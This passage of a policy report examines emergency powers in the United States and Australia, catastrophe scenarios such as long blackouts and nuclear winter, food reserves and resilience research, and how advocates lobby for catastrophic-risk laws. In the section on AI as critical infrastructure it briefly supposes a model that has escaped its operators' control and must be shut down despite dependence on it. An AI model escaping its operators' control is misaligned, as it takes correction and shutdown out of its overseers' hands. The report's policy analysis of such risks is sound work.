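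Congress has therefore repeatedly renewed the Act but has not yet modernised it. A House committee approved H.R. 7688 by 41 votes to none in April 2026, but the bill still had no Senate companion in mid-August. In June, Representative French Hill offered an amendment to the next defence bill that would extend the Act to 2031 without other changes (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*). Another amendment would add the modernisation package to the same bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

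These votes are weak evidence of support for Global Shield's agenda, because a member who votes for a stopgap bill is mainly voting to keep the government open. The committee vote is better evidence, though it also reflects interest in minerals, shipbuilding and competition with China.

The government may still have options if the Defense Production Act's powers lapse. They also lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War, and the government used other laws to give military orders priority. The Act's authority for voluntary agreements never expires. In June 2026 President Trump found that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs", as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. The Act requires this finding before the government can start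 work on such agreements.

But the other laws that helped during the Gulf War mainly concern military supplies, and a lapse during a civilian catastrophe could be much worse. Congress can renew the Act in a day if its members can reach Washington, but they might not be able to after a nuclear attack or in the first weeks of a lethal pandemic.

### Keeping the government running

Continuity-of-operations planning is meant to keep federal agencies working in such conditions. Each agency identifies its essential functions, such as paying benefits or tracking aircraft, and decides who takes over if its leaders die or can't be reached. It also needs a backup site, copies of vital records, and communications that don't depend on the main office. If the headquarters can't function at all, staff elsewhere take over its duties. Under federal guidance, agencies should generally restart their essential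 functions within 12 hours and continue them for 30 days or until normal work resumes.

These plans suit a fire, a snowstorm or an attack on one city, but they seem less adequate for a catastrophe lasting years. An agency that moves from Washington to Colorado still needs electricity, food and staff who are willing to leave their families. The thirty-day period is also short for rebuilding a food supply.

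Congress dropped a review of these plans from the 2022 Act, but President Trump ordered a separate one in March 2025. Section 3 of Executive Order 14239 gave the national security adviser 180 days, until September 2025, to review all national continuity policies and recommend changes. The order doesn't require anyone to publish the review or to test the plans against a global catastrophe, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the review improved the plans.

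Congress has also tried to extend continuity planning to the economy. A 2021 law required the President to produce a plan for restoring essential economic activity after a severe disruption, and to update it at least every three years. In 2023 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency responded that existing plans were sufficient and a separate one wasn't needed. Those plans might be enough for a regional blackout, but it is hard to accept that they would be enough under the conditions in section 824 of the 2022 Act, in which state governments barely function and the military can't help much.

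### Australia's last-resort powers

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act covers 11 sectors, including energy, water, health care, food and communications. Many owners of important assets must run a risk management programme, and some must report cyberattacks. Part 3A gives the Minister for Home Affairs the Act's strongest powers, which officials describe as a last resort.

The Minister can authorise the government to demand information from a company, order it to take or stop an action, or have the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, intervene in its computer systems. The incident must be serious enough to threaten the country's social or economic stability, defence or national security, and the Minister must conclude that no existing regulatory system could deal with it effectively. Before ordering a company to act, the Minister must be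 satisfied that the company is unwilling or unable to resolve the problem itself.

At first these powers applied only to cyber incidents. Amendments in 2024 extended the information and action directions to all hazards, so the Minister can now use them after a flood, an explosion or a supply failure. The Signals Directorate can still intervene only in cyber incidents.

Global Shield Australia's *Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2025) supports the wider powers but treats them as untested. It made eight recommendations to a review of the Act in December 2025. The main ones differ from existing arrangements as follows.

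| Subject | Existing arrangement | Global Shield Australia's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| National assessment of infrastructure risk | An annual review, which no law requires | A legal duty to produce one at least every three years |
| Last-resort powers | Wide legal authority, but no tested plan for using it | A detailed framework, guidance for companies and regular exercises |
| AI data centres | Covered if they mainly serve government or other critical infrastructure and handle its important data | Covered if they train or serve frontier AI models |
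| AI models | Left to existing laws for each sector | A way to regulate models once essential services depend on them |
| The most important systems | Extra duties for cyber risks | Extra duties for all hazards |

The government had made no known public commitment to any of these changes by early December 2026. Its 2025 National AI Plan goes in the opposite direction on AI by relying on existing laws for each sector. The 2024 amendments show that ministers were willing to widen the Act to all hazards, but they came before this submission, so they are not evidence of how ministers will respond to it.

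The case for a framework and exercises is strong, and neither needs new legislation. Banks, water companies and security firms have told the government that they don't know exactly what would trigger the powers or how officials would use them. Suppose a water company is directed to keep pumping while a health regulator tells it to stop because the water is unsafe. Its managers should already know which instruction takes precedence. Global Shield Australia wants the framework to settle such conflicts in advance, and to set out who decides, how companies are protected and how the intervention ends.

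Global Shield Australia wants a risk assessment focused on systemic, catastrophic and cascading disruption, but the word "catastrophic" does not appear in its draft law. The draft would require the government to cover all material threats to infrastructure, assess their likelihood and impact, and consider how failures might spread. Officials could comply by writing only about floods, bushfires and ordinary cyberattacks. An Australian law could prevent this by naming extreme threats, as the American Act does.

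The draft has one advantage over the American Act. It would require the Minister to put the assessment, or a declassified version, before Parliament within 15 sitting days of receiving it, so journalists and opposition politicians would notice if it never arrived.

### AI as critical infrastructure

A hospital that uses an AI model to schedule surgery can go back to phones and paper if the model fails for an afternoon. But a week's failure could be dangerous if the hospital has dismissed its schedulers and the same model also runs its pharmacy and its suppliers' warehouses. In its submission, Global Shield Australia describes this growing dependence as a four-stage path, from AI as an optional tool to AI as something society can barely function without. It places Australia between the second stage, in which businesses need AI to stay competitive, and the third, in which most critical infrastructure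 uses it.

This dependence deserves serious attention. Many services may rely on the same few models, so one fault could affect all of them at once. A faulty model could also give slightly wrong answers for days while everything appears to work, whereas people usually notice when ordinary software crashes.

The present law might not cover the data centres that run these models. A data centre counts as critical infrastructure only if it wholly or mainly serves government bodies or other critical infrastructure, and handles data that matters to their business. In the submission's example, a centre in Sydney trains a model that later supports the power grid, hospitals and banks. The centre's main customer during training is an AI company, and most of its customers afterwards may be ordinary businesses. It could therefore stay outside the Act even as the country comes to depend on it.

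Global Shield Australia would cover such centres whoever their customers are, perhaps above a threshold of computing power. It would add the models later, once enough essential services depended on them, replacements were hard to find and recovery from a failure would take too long. This order is sensible because a government can inspect a centre more easily than it can judge a model.

However, the proposal combines two dangers that may need opposite responses. The government wants to keep a model running if a hospital depends on it, but may need to switch it off if it has escaped its operators' control. The more essential the model is, the more harm a shutdown would cause and the longer ministers would hesitate. A useful exercise would therefore make ministers choose between keeping the model running and switching it off, and would require hospitals and power companies to show that they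 could work without it for a week.

Territory also limits emergency powers. Australians use many AI models that run in other countries, and an order to a data centre in Sydney can't stop a copy of a model in Texas. Australia could still isolate its own systems, but for anything more it would need help from the foreign company or government.

### Six weeks without power

In a hypothetical blackout, attackers damage large transformers and the computers that control the grid, cutting power to several states for six weeks. Water pumps, mobile networks, petrol stations and card payments soon fail too. The table follows the same event in the United States and Australia to show what these powers can and can't do.

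| Need | American authority | Australian authority | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out what has failed | Demand information from companies under Title VII | Information directions | Working phones and people who know the answer |
| Restore control systems | Priority orders for equipment and services | Action directions, or intervention by the Signals Directorate | Specialists who know the particular systems |
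| Keep hospitals running | Priority orders for diesel; voluntary agreements between suppliers | Action directions to fuel and health companies; separate fuel emergency law | Fuel, tankers and drivers |
| Replace transformers | Priority orders; Title III funding for factories | Action directions to grid companies | Spare transformers and factory capacity |
| Keep government working | Continuity plans | Government crisis plans | Staff, fuel and communications after the first month |

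In the first days of a catastrophe, communication matters most. In a power cut, mobile phone masts without generators usually fail within hours, when their batteries run down. Officials can't direct a company they can't reach, whatever their legal powers, so radios and agreed meeting places would help more than another emergency power.

Hospitals soon need fuel urgently. If 300 hospitals each burn 6,000 litres of diesel a day, they need 1.8 million litres a day, or 60 deliveries by tankers carrying 30,000 litres each. A priority order can direct those tankers to hospitals instead of shopping centres, but it won't get the diesel delivered if the depot has no electricity to pump it or the drivers are looking after their families.

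Transformers are the hardest problem. Suppose the attackers destroy 45, the grid companies have 10 spares, and factories can deliver five a month to the affected country. The companies need 35 more, so full repair takes seven months, and some places face a much longer emergency than the six-week blackout in the original plan. Securing all five each month may depend on a priority order, but only a larger stock or faster production can shorten the wait further. If the companies had stored 20 more transformers, they would need only 15 new ones and could finish in three months.

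The problem is worse because the United States imports many of its large transformers, and a priority order under American law doesn't bind a factory in South Korea. If the same catastrophe has damaged other countries' grids, their governments will probably want the transformers too.

Some proposed reforms would add capacity as well as authority. Global Shield Australia suggests that the government could require operators of the country's most important systems to show that they can keep running for a minimum period after losing key suppliers. To comply, a hospital or water company would have to store fuel and spare parts or arrange another source. Customers or taxpayers would most likely pay for this, but officials could easily check the benefit, for example by measuring how much diesel is in a tank.

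H.R. 7688 would require agencies that use the Defense Production Act to report every year on their most urgent industrial needs, including the results of a tabletop exercise. It would also have government auditors study stockpiles and goods that take a long time to make. These reports could reveal the transformer problem before an attack, but they would help only if someone bought the transformers.

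### Do ordinary arrangements scale up?

*What Makes Catastrophic Incidents Different?* (Stullken, Lauland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study for the Department of Homeland Security, gives three reasons to doubt that a larger emergency simply needs more of everything. Catastrophic incidents generally have more severe consequences than other disasters, cover a larger area and last longer, and each of these differences creates its own problems for emergency managers.

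The size of the affected area matters because ordinary disaster plans depend on borrowing help from neighbouring regions. Suppose a country has ten regions, each with ten repair crews. Each affected region needs 40 crews, and each unaffected region can lend five.

| Regions struck | Crews needed | Crews available | Share of need met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | All of it |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 75% |
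| 5 | 200 | 75 | 38% |
| 10 | 400 | 100 | 25% |

The arrangement works well for one region and already falls short for two. More generally, let *N* be the number of regions and *k* the number struck. Each region has *c* crews, a stricken one needs *d*, and an unaffected one can lend *l*. Help is insufficient when

*k* × *d* > *k* × *c* + (*N* − *k*) × *l*

When more disasters strike at once, the need for aid grows and fewer partners can provide it. A country that tests its mutual aid only against single disasters will therefore overestimate how well it works.

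Even these figures are optimistic, because they include all of the stricken regions' own crews. The Washington Military Department, which handles emergency management in Washington State, assumes in its planning guidance that a catastrophe could overwhelm local responders through losses of people, buildings and equipment, and that neighbouring communities are hit just as badly. If all ten regions were struck and lost half their crews, the country could meet only an eighth of the need.

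Long emergencies cause a different kind of failure. A crew can work long shifts for three days after a storm. Over six weeks, its members need rest, food and a way to care for their families, so the same number of people do less work each day. Stocks of fuel and spare parts also run down.

A severe enough event can disable the organisations that are supposed to respond to it. After Hurricane Katrina, the sociologist Enrico Quarantelli argued in SSRC's *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters* that catastrophes differ in kind from disasters, just as disasters differ from everyday emergencies. For example, a catastrophe may destroy the fire station that would normally respond to a house fire.

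This is evidence against the simplest version of all-hazards planning, in which a government writes one plan and scales it up as needed. It doesn't refute the whole approach, because the functions stay the same. But a plan for a catastrophe has to assume less outside help, fewer staff and a longer wait, much as section 824 does.

Stullken and colleagues identify eight factors that can help emergency managers recognise a potential catastrophe early, and suggest questions they could ask while planning and during an incident. Early recognition could save a lot of time, since according to the Washington guidance, officials will probably need several days to understand what has happened. If hospitals have three days of generator fuel, a government that waits until it fully understands the situation before organising deliveries may act after the generators have stopped.

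Officials who act early will also sometimes act by mistake. A large regional storm may at first look like a national catastrophe, and officials who take control of fuel because of that misjudgment will anger the people who go without. They can reduce the harm from such mistakes by starting with steps that are easy to reverse. For example, they could ask companies to count their stocks and prepare tankers before ordering any deliveries.

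### The danger of overreach

Governments can also use emergency powers, such as the power to redirect fuel, to reward their friends when there is no catastrophe. According to Schadlow, Senator Phil Gramm called the Defense Production Act "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law". In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026), writing for the free-market Cato Institute, contends that presidents of both parties have used the law to subsidise favoured industries by stretching the meaning of national defence.

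Recent spending supports part of that complaint. In 2025 Congress set aside $1 billion for purchases under the Act. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) found that the administration had announced up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants, up to $75 million for a coal export terminal in California, up to $50 million for power transmission in Virginia and West Virginia, and $42 million for a gas pipeline to New York. These total up to $592 million. Officials announced the pipeline and transmission projects shortly before the midterm elections, alongside Republican members of Congress who faced difficult races.

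A politically timed project can still be useful. New transmission lines could help a region survive the failure of other lines, and the President's finding on the grid also covers transformers, which a country might badly need in the blackout scenario. An export terminal is much harder to defend as protection against a domestic shortage. But the definitions are so broad that a President can describe almost any energy project as necessary for national defence, which makes it difficult to separate the two kinds of project.

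In October 2026 President Trump invoked the Defense Production Act, formally determining that shortfalls in energy production were a risk to national defence (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). The administration expected the Act to raise refinery output and lower fuel prices. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) reported that experts were sceptical. Their doubts resemble Brown's warning that legal authority doesn't create industrial capacity. If people come to see the Act as a tool for lowering petrol prices before an election, they may be less willing to accept rationing under the same law in a catastrophe.

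H.R. 7688, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), contains several safeguards. The President could use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The government could control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market for no more than a year, with one extension of up to 180 days after a report to Congress. Title III money could not go to companies in which the President, the Vice President, committee members or their close relatives hold at least a 20 per cent stake.

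The emergency requirement is weaker than it looks, since the President decides when to declare a national emergency and dozens of declarations are already in force. It might also complicate the military's routine orders, which don't normally respond to a particular emergency. The time limit is a better safeguard because it applies whatever reason the President gives. But a volcanic winter could keep food scarce for longer than 18 months, so Congress might have to pass a new law during a famine.

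Under the bill, a President would have to explain more spending to Congress but would need its permission less often. At present, Congress must pass a law before the government spends more than $50 million on certain Title III purchases and subsidies to fix a single shortfall, but the President can waive this requirement. The President did so in every energy determination of April 2026, and President Biden had done so in 2023. The bill would abolish both the waiver and the need for a law, and would instead require that Congress be notified of spending above $100 million. It would also let the fund carry over $2 billion from year to year, compared with $750 million now.

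Expiry dates make planning harder, but they are also a safeguard because they give Congress a regular chance to examine how the President has used a law. The three short extensions since November 2025 gave companies little certainty and left the Act's powers almost unchanged. A five-year renewal with a full public review before each expiry would be better for both planning and oversight. Congress could also provide for a brief automatic extension if a catastrophe prevented it from meeting.

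Australia relies more on legal tests applied when a power is used. A direction to a company must be proportionate and technically feasible, an authorisation lasts at most 20 days unless the Minister makes a new one, and the Prime Minister and Defence Minister must agree before the Signals Directorate intervenes. These limits are tighter than a general reference to national defence, but they still leave ministers to judge what is necessary, and those ministers will be frightened and short of information. Exercises could help here as well, by showing whether officials use the strongest power when a phone call to the company would be enough.

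Continuity plans are the hardest of these instruments to check because keeping them secret from enemies also keeps critics from examining them. Since the 1950s, American officials have drafted emergency orders in advance for a President to sign, and Congress doesn't routinely see them. A few members of the relevant committees could review these drafts in private without revealing sensitive details such as bunker locations.

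## Preventing catastrophes or preparing to survive them

Nobody can stop a supervolcano from erupting, so preparation is the only defence against one. Governments could prevent a nuclear war, however, and the money they spend on preparing to survive one might do more good in arms control. *No place to hide?*, a 2026 review of research on resilience, describes prevention as always preferable. That is right as a ranking of outcomes, but it doesn't settle how governments should divide a budget between prevention and preparation.

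Suppose a catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year and would kill 10 million people, an average of 100,000 deaths a year. Cutting the probability by a fifth saves 20,000 lives a year on average, and so does cutting the death toll by a fifth. The better choice is whichever costs less. Doing both saves 36,000 lives, not 40,000, because preparations are no use against a catastrophe that never happens. If prevention cuts the probability by a share *a* and preparation cuts the toll by a share *b*, the share of expected deaths that remains is

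(1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

The first steps in both prevention and preparation are usually the cheapest, so a government that has worked only on prevention should probably spend something on preparation. The main exception is a catastrophe that allows no recovery, which might be true of some AI scenarios. In that case, *b* is close to zero and nearly all the money should go to prevention.

Good prevention can also make preparation look worse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that preventing mostly recoverable catastrophes makes those that still occur less likely to be recoverable, even though it reduces the total risk. If eight of ten equally likely catastrophes are recoverable and prevention stops four of the eight, the recoverable share drops from 80 to 67 per cent.

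### Losing sunlight, power or trade

When a nuclear war, an eruption or an asteroid impact sends particles into the air, the height they reach largely determines the damage. Rain and settling clear particles from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but they can stay for years in the stratosphere, above the weather. Soot also absorbs sunlight and heats the surrounding air, which carries it higher. According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), land would then cool quickly and rainfall would change within about two weeks.

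Other catastrophes cut food supplies without dimming the sun. A long blackout across a continent would stop fertiliser factories, cold stores and fuel pumps. A breakdown in shipping could cause shortages in a country that depends on imports. Boyd and Wilson (2025), in *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance*, call isolation from trade New Zealand's most important systemic vulnerability, because it would follow from almost every global catastrophe.

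### How many people would a nuclear war starve?

The leading estimate comes from Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock*. They studied six hypothetical wars, five between India and Pakistan and one between the United States and Russia, that would put 5 to 150 teragrams (million tonnes) of soot into the upper atmosphere. They used a climate model to calculate the changes in temperature, rain and sunlight, and fed these into models of marine fisheries and of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat. They then compared the calories left in each country with its people's needs.

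| Weapons used | Soot (teragrams) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

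The smallest war would cut crop calories by about 7 per cent over the first five years, and the largest by about 90 per cent at the worst point. The famine figures assume that international trade stops and that each country shares its food to keep as many people alive as possible. Xia and colleagues found that wasting less food would help little, but they did not model a large switch to cold-tolerant crops or factory-made foods. Their figures therefore show how many deaths preparation could try to prevent, as well as how bad the war would be.

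Scientists disagree most about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. ÓhÉigeartaigh contrasts these results with work by Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, who simulated the fires from a 100-weapon exchange and found that little soot would rise that high. Robock and others objected that the simulated target, a suburb of Atlanta, contained too little fuel to represent a crowded South Asian city.

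The National Academies committee reviewed the research for Congress without doing its own modelling, and did not settle the dispute. It found large uncertainties about how much of a modern city would burn, how high the smoke would rise and how quickly rain would remove it. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the number in Xia's largest war. The committee thought a country was more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it. Five billion deaths is therefore best read as a severe case. However, the number of warheads is only a rough guide to how much soot a war would produce, because 400 warheads on cities could start more fires than 2,000 on remote missile silos.

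Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that university and civilian government scientists mostly predict severe cooling after a nuclear war, while scientists at the weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interest in a credible first strike has influenced their work. That may be so, but we can't determine how much of a city would burn from either side's motives. A United Nations panel is expected to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

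Preparation doesn't have to wait for the panel, because a large volcanic eruption would cool the planet even without soot. The dispute matters more for how large the plans should be. Reserves and open trade might be enough after an eruption the size of Tambora's, but after a nuclear war that sent 150 teragrams of soot into the atmosphere, people would have to replace most of the world's farming.

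### Keeping people fed

Food reserves are the only proposed tool that works from the first day of a catastrophe. At half a kilogram of dry grain per person per day, New Zealand's 5.3 million people would need about 970,000 tonnes for a year. At an illustrative price of $250 a tonne, the grain would cost about $240 million, or $46 a person, not including storage or replacing old stock. The American law of 2022 requires a strategy for meeting such needs but does not provide for buying grain.

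Reserves are much harder to build for the whole world. A year's supply would be about 1.5 billion tonnes, roughly half the annual cereal harvest, and would cost about $375 billion at the same price. Buying it quickly would push up prices and leave poor people hungry now. A few months' supply is more realistic and would give farmers and factories time to adapt. The grain that farmers feed to livestock is also an unplanned reserve, since people could eat much of it.

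Farmers could also move cold-tolerant crops to places that are now too warm for them. The main constraint is seed, because in a severe sunlight loss most countries would have no suitable varieties within their borders. If a gene bank supplied 10 kilograms of the right wheat and each harvest multiplied it 25-fold, five harvests would produce about 98,000 tonnes, enough to sow roughly 800,000 hectares, but the worst years might already be over by then. Growing more of these varieties beforehand would cost little and shorten the wait by several years.

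*Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* tests this option for New Zealand. It assumes that all trade ends, even with Australia, and leaves out food awaiting export. Current production of frost-resistant crops would fall 26 per cent short of the country's food energy needs after a war without a nuclear winter, and 71 per cent short after a war with the most severe nuclear winter. Milk powder and frozen meat would fill part of the gap for a while, but farmers would still have to plant far more wheat, carrots and other frost-resistant crops.

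The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research organisation directed by David Denkenberger, studies foods that need little or no sunlight. Seaweed, for example, grows quickly in cool, dim water. Engineers could convert paper mills to make sugar from wood, and bacteria that feed on natural gas can produce protein. In *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, ALLFED researchers worked out diets from such foods for use after a nuclear war that puts 150 teragrams of soot into the atmosphere. The diets met most nutritional needs but were short of some vitamins, including D, E and K.

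That result depends on an effective response, and the researchers say the postwar state of industry, energy and trade is a major uncertainty. Converted mills and protein factories would be nearly useless in a long blackout. Nobody has made these foods at anywhere near the scale an emergency would require, so estimates of their cost and speed are still largely theoretical. The pilot projects that Jehn proposes would cheaply replace some of those estimates with measurements.

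Farming plans in rich countries depend on fuel. In a 2023 study, Boyd, Wilson and three colleagues estimated that farming enough wheat to feed New Zealand would take as little as 5.4 million litres of diesel a year, compared with 38.7 million litres for the same food energy from milk. At a dollar a litre, the diesel for wheat would cost about $5.4 million a year. Diesel deteriorates in storage, so someone has to keep using and replacing it. If cold weather halved the yield, farmers would need about twice the land and twice the fuel. Boyd and Wilson also suggest making biofuel from canola, tallow or wood, which could continue after the stored diesel ran out.

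Manufacturing and transport are weaker points. New Zealand has a small industrial base and would need medicines and spare parts for its tractors and power stations. Adapt Research also finds the country's coastal and interisland shipping far from ready for a catastrophe. Most of the wheat grows in the South Island and most of the people live in the North Island, so feeding the population could depend as much on having a few ships as on the harvest.

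Trade agreements are probably the cheapest tool. After the Tambora eruption, imports from Russia helped Europe avert famine. But Baum (2018) notes in *Resilience to global catastrophe* that supply chains with little spare stock can also spread a failure around the world. New Zealand could agree now to exchange dairy products for Australian medicines and machinery after a catastrophe. Fuel would be harder to secure this way because Australia imports most of its own.

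In Live Science's *Where on Earth is safest from global catastrophe?*, Jehn doubts that governments could negotiate a good compromise after a catastrophe. But a government with hungry citizens might ignore a promise made beforehand. An agreement that let each exporter feed its own people first, then required it to sell a fixed share of its remaining food, would be easier to keep than a complete ban on export restrictions.

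### What 152 papers show about resilience

Jehn and seven colleagues wrote *No place to hide?* to find out which places could best withstand these catastrophes, and why. They searched a catalogue of academic work and found 3,200 documents. One reviewer cut these to 551 by screening titles and abstracts, and three reviewers then cut the list to 147 and finally to 75. Much of the relevant research on volcanoes, for example, never mentions global catastrophe, so invited experts added another 77 documents, without following a shared search method.

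Just over half of the 152 papers therefore came from experts' own knowledge of their fields. The reviewers counted anything a paper linked to resilience, even if only one paper mentioned it, and accepted historical, modelled or theoretical evidence. This method is good for collecting ideas but can't show which matter most. The reviewers also found little research on resilience to volcanic catastrophes, large cyberattacks or electromagnetic pulses, and give no costs for the measures they recommend.

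The review found Australia to be the most resilient country, but that finding partly reflects who does the research. The reviewers acknowledge that a small group wrote many of the papers on Australia and New Zealand. Boyd, who belongs to that group, co-wrote the review, and at least one reviewer is affiliated with ALLFED, so the review is not an independent test of either research programme. Denkenberger, who was not involved in the review, told Live Science that a useful next step would be to quantify how likely and severe the catastrophes are and how much each source of resilience matters.

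The conflicts between sources of resilience are more useful to planners than the ranking of countries.

| Feature of a country | When it helps | When it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Large industrial base | Sunlight loss, because factories can switch to making food | Long blackout, because industry depends on digital systems and complex supply chains |
| High-yield farming | Before a shock, by producing a larger surplus | When fertiliser and pesticides run out |
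| Wind and solar power | When fuel imports stop | Under a darkened sky, when both produce less |
| Modern electricity grid | Local faults, because neighbours can share power | Cyberattack, because operators may be unable to run it by hand |
| Remote location | Pandemic, because the country can close its borders | Infrastructure loss, because help is far away |

The reviewers recommend starting with measures that have few such conflicts, especially low corruption, low inequality, democratic institutions and a capable state. The review lists these as sources of resilience to all three types of catastrophe it covers. Much of the evidence is correlational, for example from Covid-19, and well-governed countries usually have other advantages that could explain their resilience. Building a capable state also takes decades, whereas a government can store diesel within a year.

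### Could preparation make war more acceptable?

Economists use the term moral hazard for people's tendency to take more risks when they are protected from the consequences. Preparing to survive a nuclear war could create this problem. In the 1980s, the astronomer Carl Sagan reasoned that even a successful first strike would endanger the attacker, because smoke from the enemy's cities would ruin harvests everywhere. Ross reports that scientists now call this "self-assured destruction". If fear of famine deters a nuclear power from attacking, storing several years' supply of food might weaken that deterrent.

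*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a paper on refuges in space, has a sensible rule for such cases, which is to deduct from a programme's claimed benefit any catastrophe risk it creates. Suppose a war would kill 100 million people directly and 900 million through famine, and preparation would save a quarter of the famine victims. Preparation would cut the toll from 1 billion to 775 million, so it would do more harm than good only if it made war at least 29 per cent more likely. If less soot meant that famine killed only 100 million, a 14 per cent increase would be enough.

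There is no good evidence that food stocks have ever made a leader more willing to use nuclear weapons, but few cases exist and leaders rarely explain such decisions honestly. Switzerland has built shelter places for almost its entire population without becoming more warlike, but it has no nuclear weapons, so its example is weak evidence about the countries that could start a nuclear war. The objection that preparing for war encourages it hardly applies to New Zealand, which also has no nuclear weapons and whose grain stores would not make the United States or Russia more likely to attack.

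The objection is stronger for nuclear powers, but stored food doesn't protect anyone from blast or fallout, and a leader willing to lose cities is unlikely to be held back by a lack of it. A government can reduce the danger further by designing its reserve for eruptions and crop failures as well as war, and continuing to work on arms control. It should be more cautious about a secret programme meant to help it win a nuclear war.

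### Who pays, and who eats?

Preparation could also draw money from prevention. Boyd and Wilson cite a 2023 United Nations review finding that governments still put responding to disasters ahead of preventing them. This gives the worry some support, although the review mainly concerned ordinary disasters. *No place to hide?* finds that most countries invest little or nothing in preparing for global catastrophes, so it can't be taking much from prevention. Britain has chosen to emphasise prevention over resilience for electromagnetic pulses. Grain and diplomacy also usually have separate budgets. The attention of the few officials and donors who work on these risks is scarcer than money, and a large food programme could use up a lot of it.

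Advocates of preparation sometimes overstate its returns. Boyd and Wilson cite a UN estimate that each dollar spent on resilience saves $15 on average. But according to the same UN report, current frameworks neglect disasters expected only once in 100 or 1,000 years, so the average is a poor guide to the value of preparing for a nuclear winter. The cost of a particular food reserve and the number of people it could feed would be better evidence.

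The complaint that preparation favours rich countries is harder to answer. Rich countries can buy reserves, build food factories and outbid others for whatever grain remains. Even if the world still produced enough food, people who already spend most of their income on it could not pay three times the price. But poorer places have some advantages. Small farms that use little fertiliser would lose less of their harvest in an infrastructure collapse, and seaweed could grow well in South East Asia and near the mouths of the Niger and Congo.

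The reviewers suggest that Australia and New Zealand could hold food stocks for other countries and coordinate the international response. They also report a proposal to store food high in the equatorial Andes, near cities such as La Paz, which would lose less sunlight and be out of reach of tsunamis. Either plan would help poor countries only if the host agreed beforehand to release the food and someone kept enough ships and fuel to deliver it. Donors could insist on both conditions before paying for any warehouses.

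## How advocates reach governments, and what they have changed

Proposals such as shared grain stores and new duties for FEMA have no effect unless a minister or legislator takes them up. A few small organisations, funded mostly by a handful of donors, try to persuade politicians to do so. It is much easier to describe their work than to establish what it has changed, because several groups usually ask for the same thing and the politicians who agree have their own reasons.

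### From a meeting to a clause in a law

Advocacy groups often hire former officials. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Action Fund on Technology & Emerging Risk* lists four people who lobbied on the Senate and House versions of the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, three of whom had worked in government. Ryan Berger had been deputy chief of staff to Senator Joni Ernst. Andy Keiser had been chief of staff to Mike Rogers, a former chairman of the House intelligence committee. Natalie Enclade had directed individual and community preparedness at FEMA, the agency that would have to carry out the bill, and had been seconded to the Senate committee that approved it.

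Clients pay such people for their contacts as well as their knowledge. In 2012 the economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost about 24 per cent of their lobbying revenue when that senator left office. The lobbyists knew as much about Congress as before, so their clients had evidently been paying partly for access. Rogers had left Congress in 2015 and no longer had a vote, but Rogers and Carson published their article supporting the bill in August 2022. ProPublica's record doesn't show whether the lobbyists were involved.

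Advocates also need a legislative vehicle, meaning a bill that is likely to pass and can carry their proposal. In March 2022, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, wanted more federal money for research on AI safety and ethics. Its US policy director, Jared Brown, was pursuing this through spending bills and a large package on competition with China, according to *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022). ProPublica's *Lobbying by Future of Life Institute* lists matching bills. It also lists the Supreme Court Security Funding Act, because Congress had replaced that bill's original text with what became the CHIPS and Science Act.

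City governments also find it easier to change something they already do. Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos studied 30 American cities that had run 73 randomised trials of letters and other messages to residents. The cities adopted the tested version in only 27 per cent of cases, and the strength of the evidence was a poor predictor of adoption. The best predictor was whether the city had been sending that message before the trial. An advocate who wants officials to plan for a nuclear winter may therefore do better to propose a new chapter in an existing plan than a new plan.

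Legislators' staff cover many subjects, so usable text can save them days of work. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbying is best understood as a subsidy of this kind, given mainly to legislators who already agree with the lobbyists. If so, Portman and Peters may have already wanted a bill on catastrophic risk, and the advocates made it easier to write.

Much of the remaining work is public. Advocates testify to committees and answer government consultations, even when the subject only partly overlaps with their own. In August 2025, for example, Global Shield Australia's *Submission to the Department of Home Affairs' Consultation on Horizon 2* (2025), written for a consultation on cyber security, asked for exercises of the government's last-resort powers and for catastrophic threats to be included in officials' annual review of infrastructure risk. Four months later,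 the group's submission on the infrastructure law asked Parliament to make a national assessment compulsory. Repeating a request in successive consultations takes little effort, and officials who read the later submission may be drafting the next bill.

Advocates can also reach officials less visibly, through expert groups. Brown belonged to a task force on AI and national security at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, according to CNAS's *Jared Brown*. Jones reports that another FLI staff member spoke at a workshop for the AI risk framework that a federal standards agency was writing. Officials are more likely to call someone for advice if they have worked together on a panel, but such calls are not publicly recorded.

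### Global Shield

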